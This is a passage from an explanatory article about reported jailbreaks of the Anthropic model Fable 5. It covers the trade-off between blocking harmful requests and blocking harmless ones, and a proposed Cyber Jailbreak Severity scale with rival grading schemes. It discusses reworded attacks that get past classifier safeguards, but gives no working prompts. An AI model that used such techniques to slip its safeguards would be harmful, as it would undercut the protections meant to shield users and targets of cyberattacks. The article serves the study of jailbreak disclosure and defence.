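| Narrow harmful | One specific harmful behaviour | A pancake recipe, but no other |
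| Universal | A whole class of harmful behaviours | Any breakfast recipe |

Anthropic classes the Amazon finding, and every other jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June, as "minor". Its first statement had called the finding "narrow" only in contrast to a universal jailbreak. Anthropic doesn't say what percentage of requests a jailbreak must work on to count as universal, so its statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak isn't directly comparable with FAR.AI's result, which used a threshold of 75%.

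Others also reported jailbreaks of Fable 5, including a researcher who published examples within days of the launch. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general public information. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that the bug-bounty company 0DIN found 11 known jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5 before the suspension cut its testing short, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The drop suggests that Anthropic's protection had improved a great deal, although 11 is a minimum and the count doesn't show how much harm each jailbreak allows.

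### The safety margin and its price

The frying-pan rule is an example of what Anthropic calls a safety margin. Its classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Fable 5 launched with a much larger margin than any earlier Anthropic model.

A margin also makes jailbreaks less useful. For example, an attacker's wording could lower a harmful request's apparent danger, as scored by a classifier from 0 to 1, from 0.9 to 0.6. A classifier that blocks requests scoring above 0.7 would let this one through, but one that blocks those above 0.5 would still stop it.

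Stricter safeguards also block more requests from legitimate users, who far outnumber attackers. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests about code are harmful. A loose setting stops 90 of them and blocks 1% of the harmless requests, which is 999. A strict setting stops 99 and blocks 5% of the harmless requests, which is 4,995. The strict setting therefore stops nine more harmful requests but blocks almost 4,000 more harmless ones.

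Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It hasn't said how many more. Users had already complained that the original safeguards were too broad. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that a classifier moved its writer's conversation from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 during a search for research on jailbreaks.

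The 99% figure covers only one technique. Anthropic doesn't report how well the classifier handles the same work presented in other ways, and reworded attacks have defeated narrow fixes before, as with the ChatGPT templates of 2023. Anthropic does say that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. Because the fix was an external safeguard, the episode is weak evidence about the model's built-in safety.

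Anthropic relaxed part of the restriction within three months. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, that model lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at hacking, but says its safeguards blocked fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch. The change fits Anthropic's view that the Amazon researchers had reached only mildly risky behaviour, though Anthropic made the decision itself.

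### Grading how bad a jailbreak is

Anthropic objected that if the government applied the same standard to every developer, new releases would essentially stop, because every safeguard in use has some narrow weakness. Resilient Cyber cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can resist every adversarial prompt. The proof does not establish how hard it is to find the prompts that get through or how much harm they allow. Developers and governments therefore need a way to decide which jailbreaks require urgent action.

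Soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | The output speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
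| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work to find | Already public |

The sum of the four scores determines a level: none (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the result, for example if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

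Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. If a jailbreak had led a model to discover the flaw that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could find it, the attacker would have gained something new and the jailbreak would have been serious. If the same jailbreak finds the flaw today, the gain is zero, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it.

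By that reasoning, the Amazon finding would probably score at or near zero for capability gain, since weaker models could do the same work. The scale therefore reflects Anthropic's position in the June dispute. An official worried about what a technique might make possible on harder targets would want assessors to test it on those targets before scoring it.

Another scale, from 0DIN, can lead to the opposite conclusion. The formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives 40% of the weight to the share of developers and models affected, and the rest to how well the jailbreak adapts to different subjects and how dangerous the answers are. A jailbreak that produces the same answer from every company's model therefore gets a higher 0DIN score, while on Anthropic's scale the wide availability of that answer may reduce the capability gain.

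Resilient Cyber considers the four axes a solid foundation but criticises them for leaving out the context in which a model is used. A jailbroken customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than a jailbroken agent that can change a company's live systems, even if the prompt is identical. CVSS, the established 0-to-10 scale for software flaws, has the same weakness, and US federal policy no longer uses it to set repair deadlines. Resilient Cyber also doubts that people will trust a scale controlled by the companies whose models it grades. It would prefer the scale to be run by a body such as OWASP, a security organisation with its own draft scale for AI. The writer is a founding member of the rival OWASP project.

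In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) share the concern about self-grading, because a developer that advertises its models' resistance to jailbreaks has a reason to understate their severity. They support the CJS scale and want other developers to join, but they also propose an independent body to receive and grade reports. They praise the channel Anthropic opened for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. The channel is unpaid but requires no confidentiality agreement, though Anthropic still required one for jailbreaks involving chemical or biological weapons.

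Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the scale, but no other developer appears to have adopted it publicly. Anthropic used the scale's terms in September, when it reported no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. That is a narrower assurance than its June statement about Fable 5, because a universal jailbreak that is hard to find and use might score below critical.

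Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a universal jailbreak of either model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report one for GPT-5.6 Sol that got the model to help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, had found none for that model with its templates, so the templates' failure on Fable 5 doesn't rule one out.
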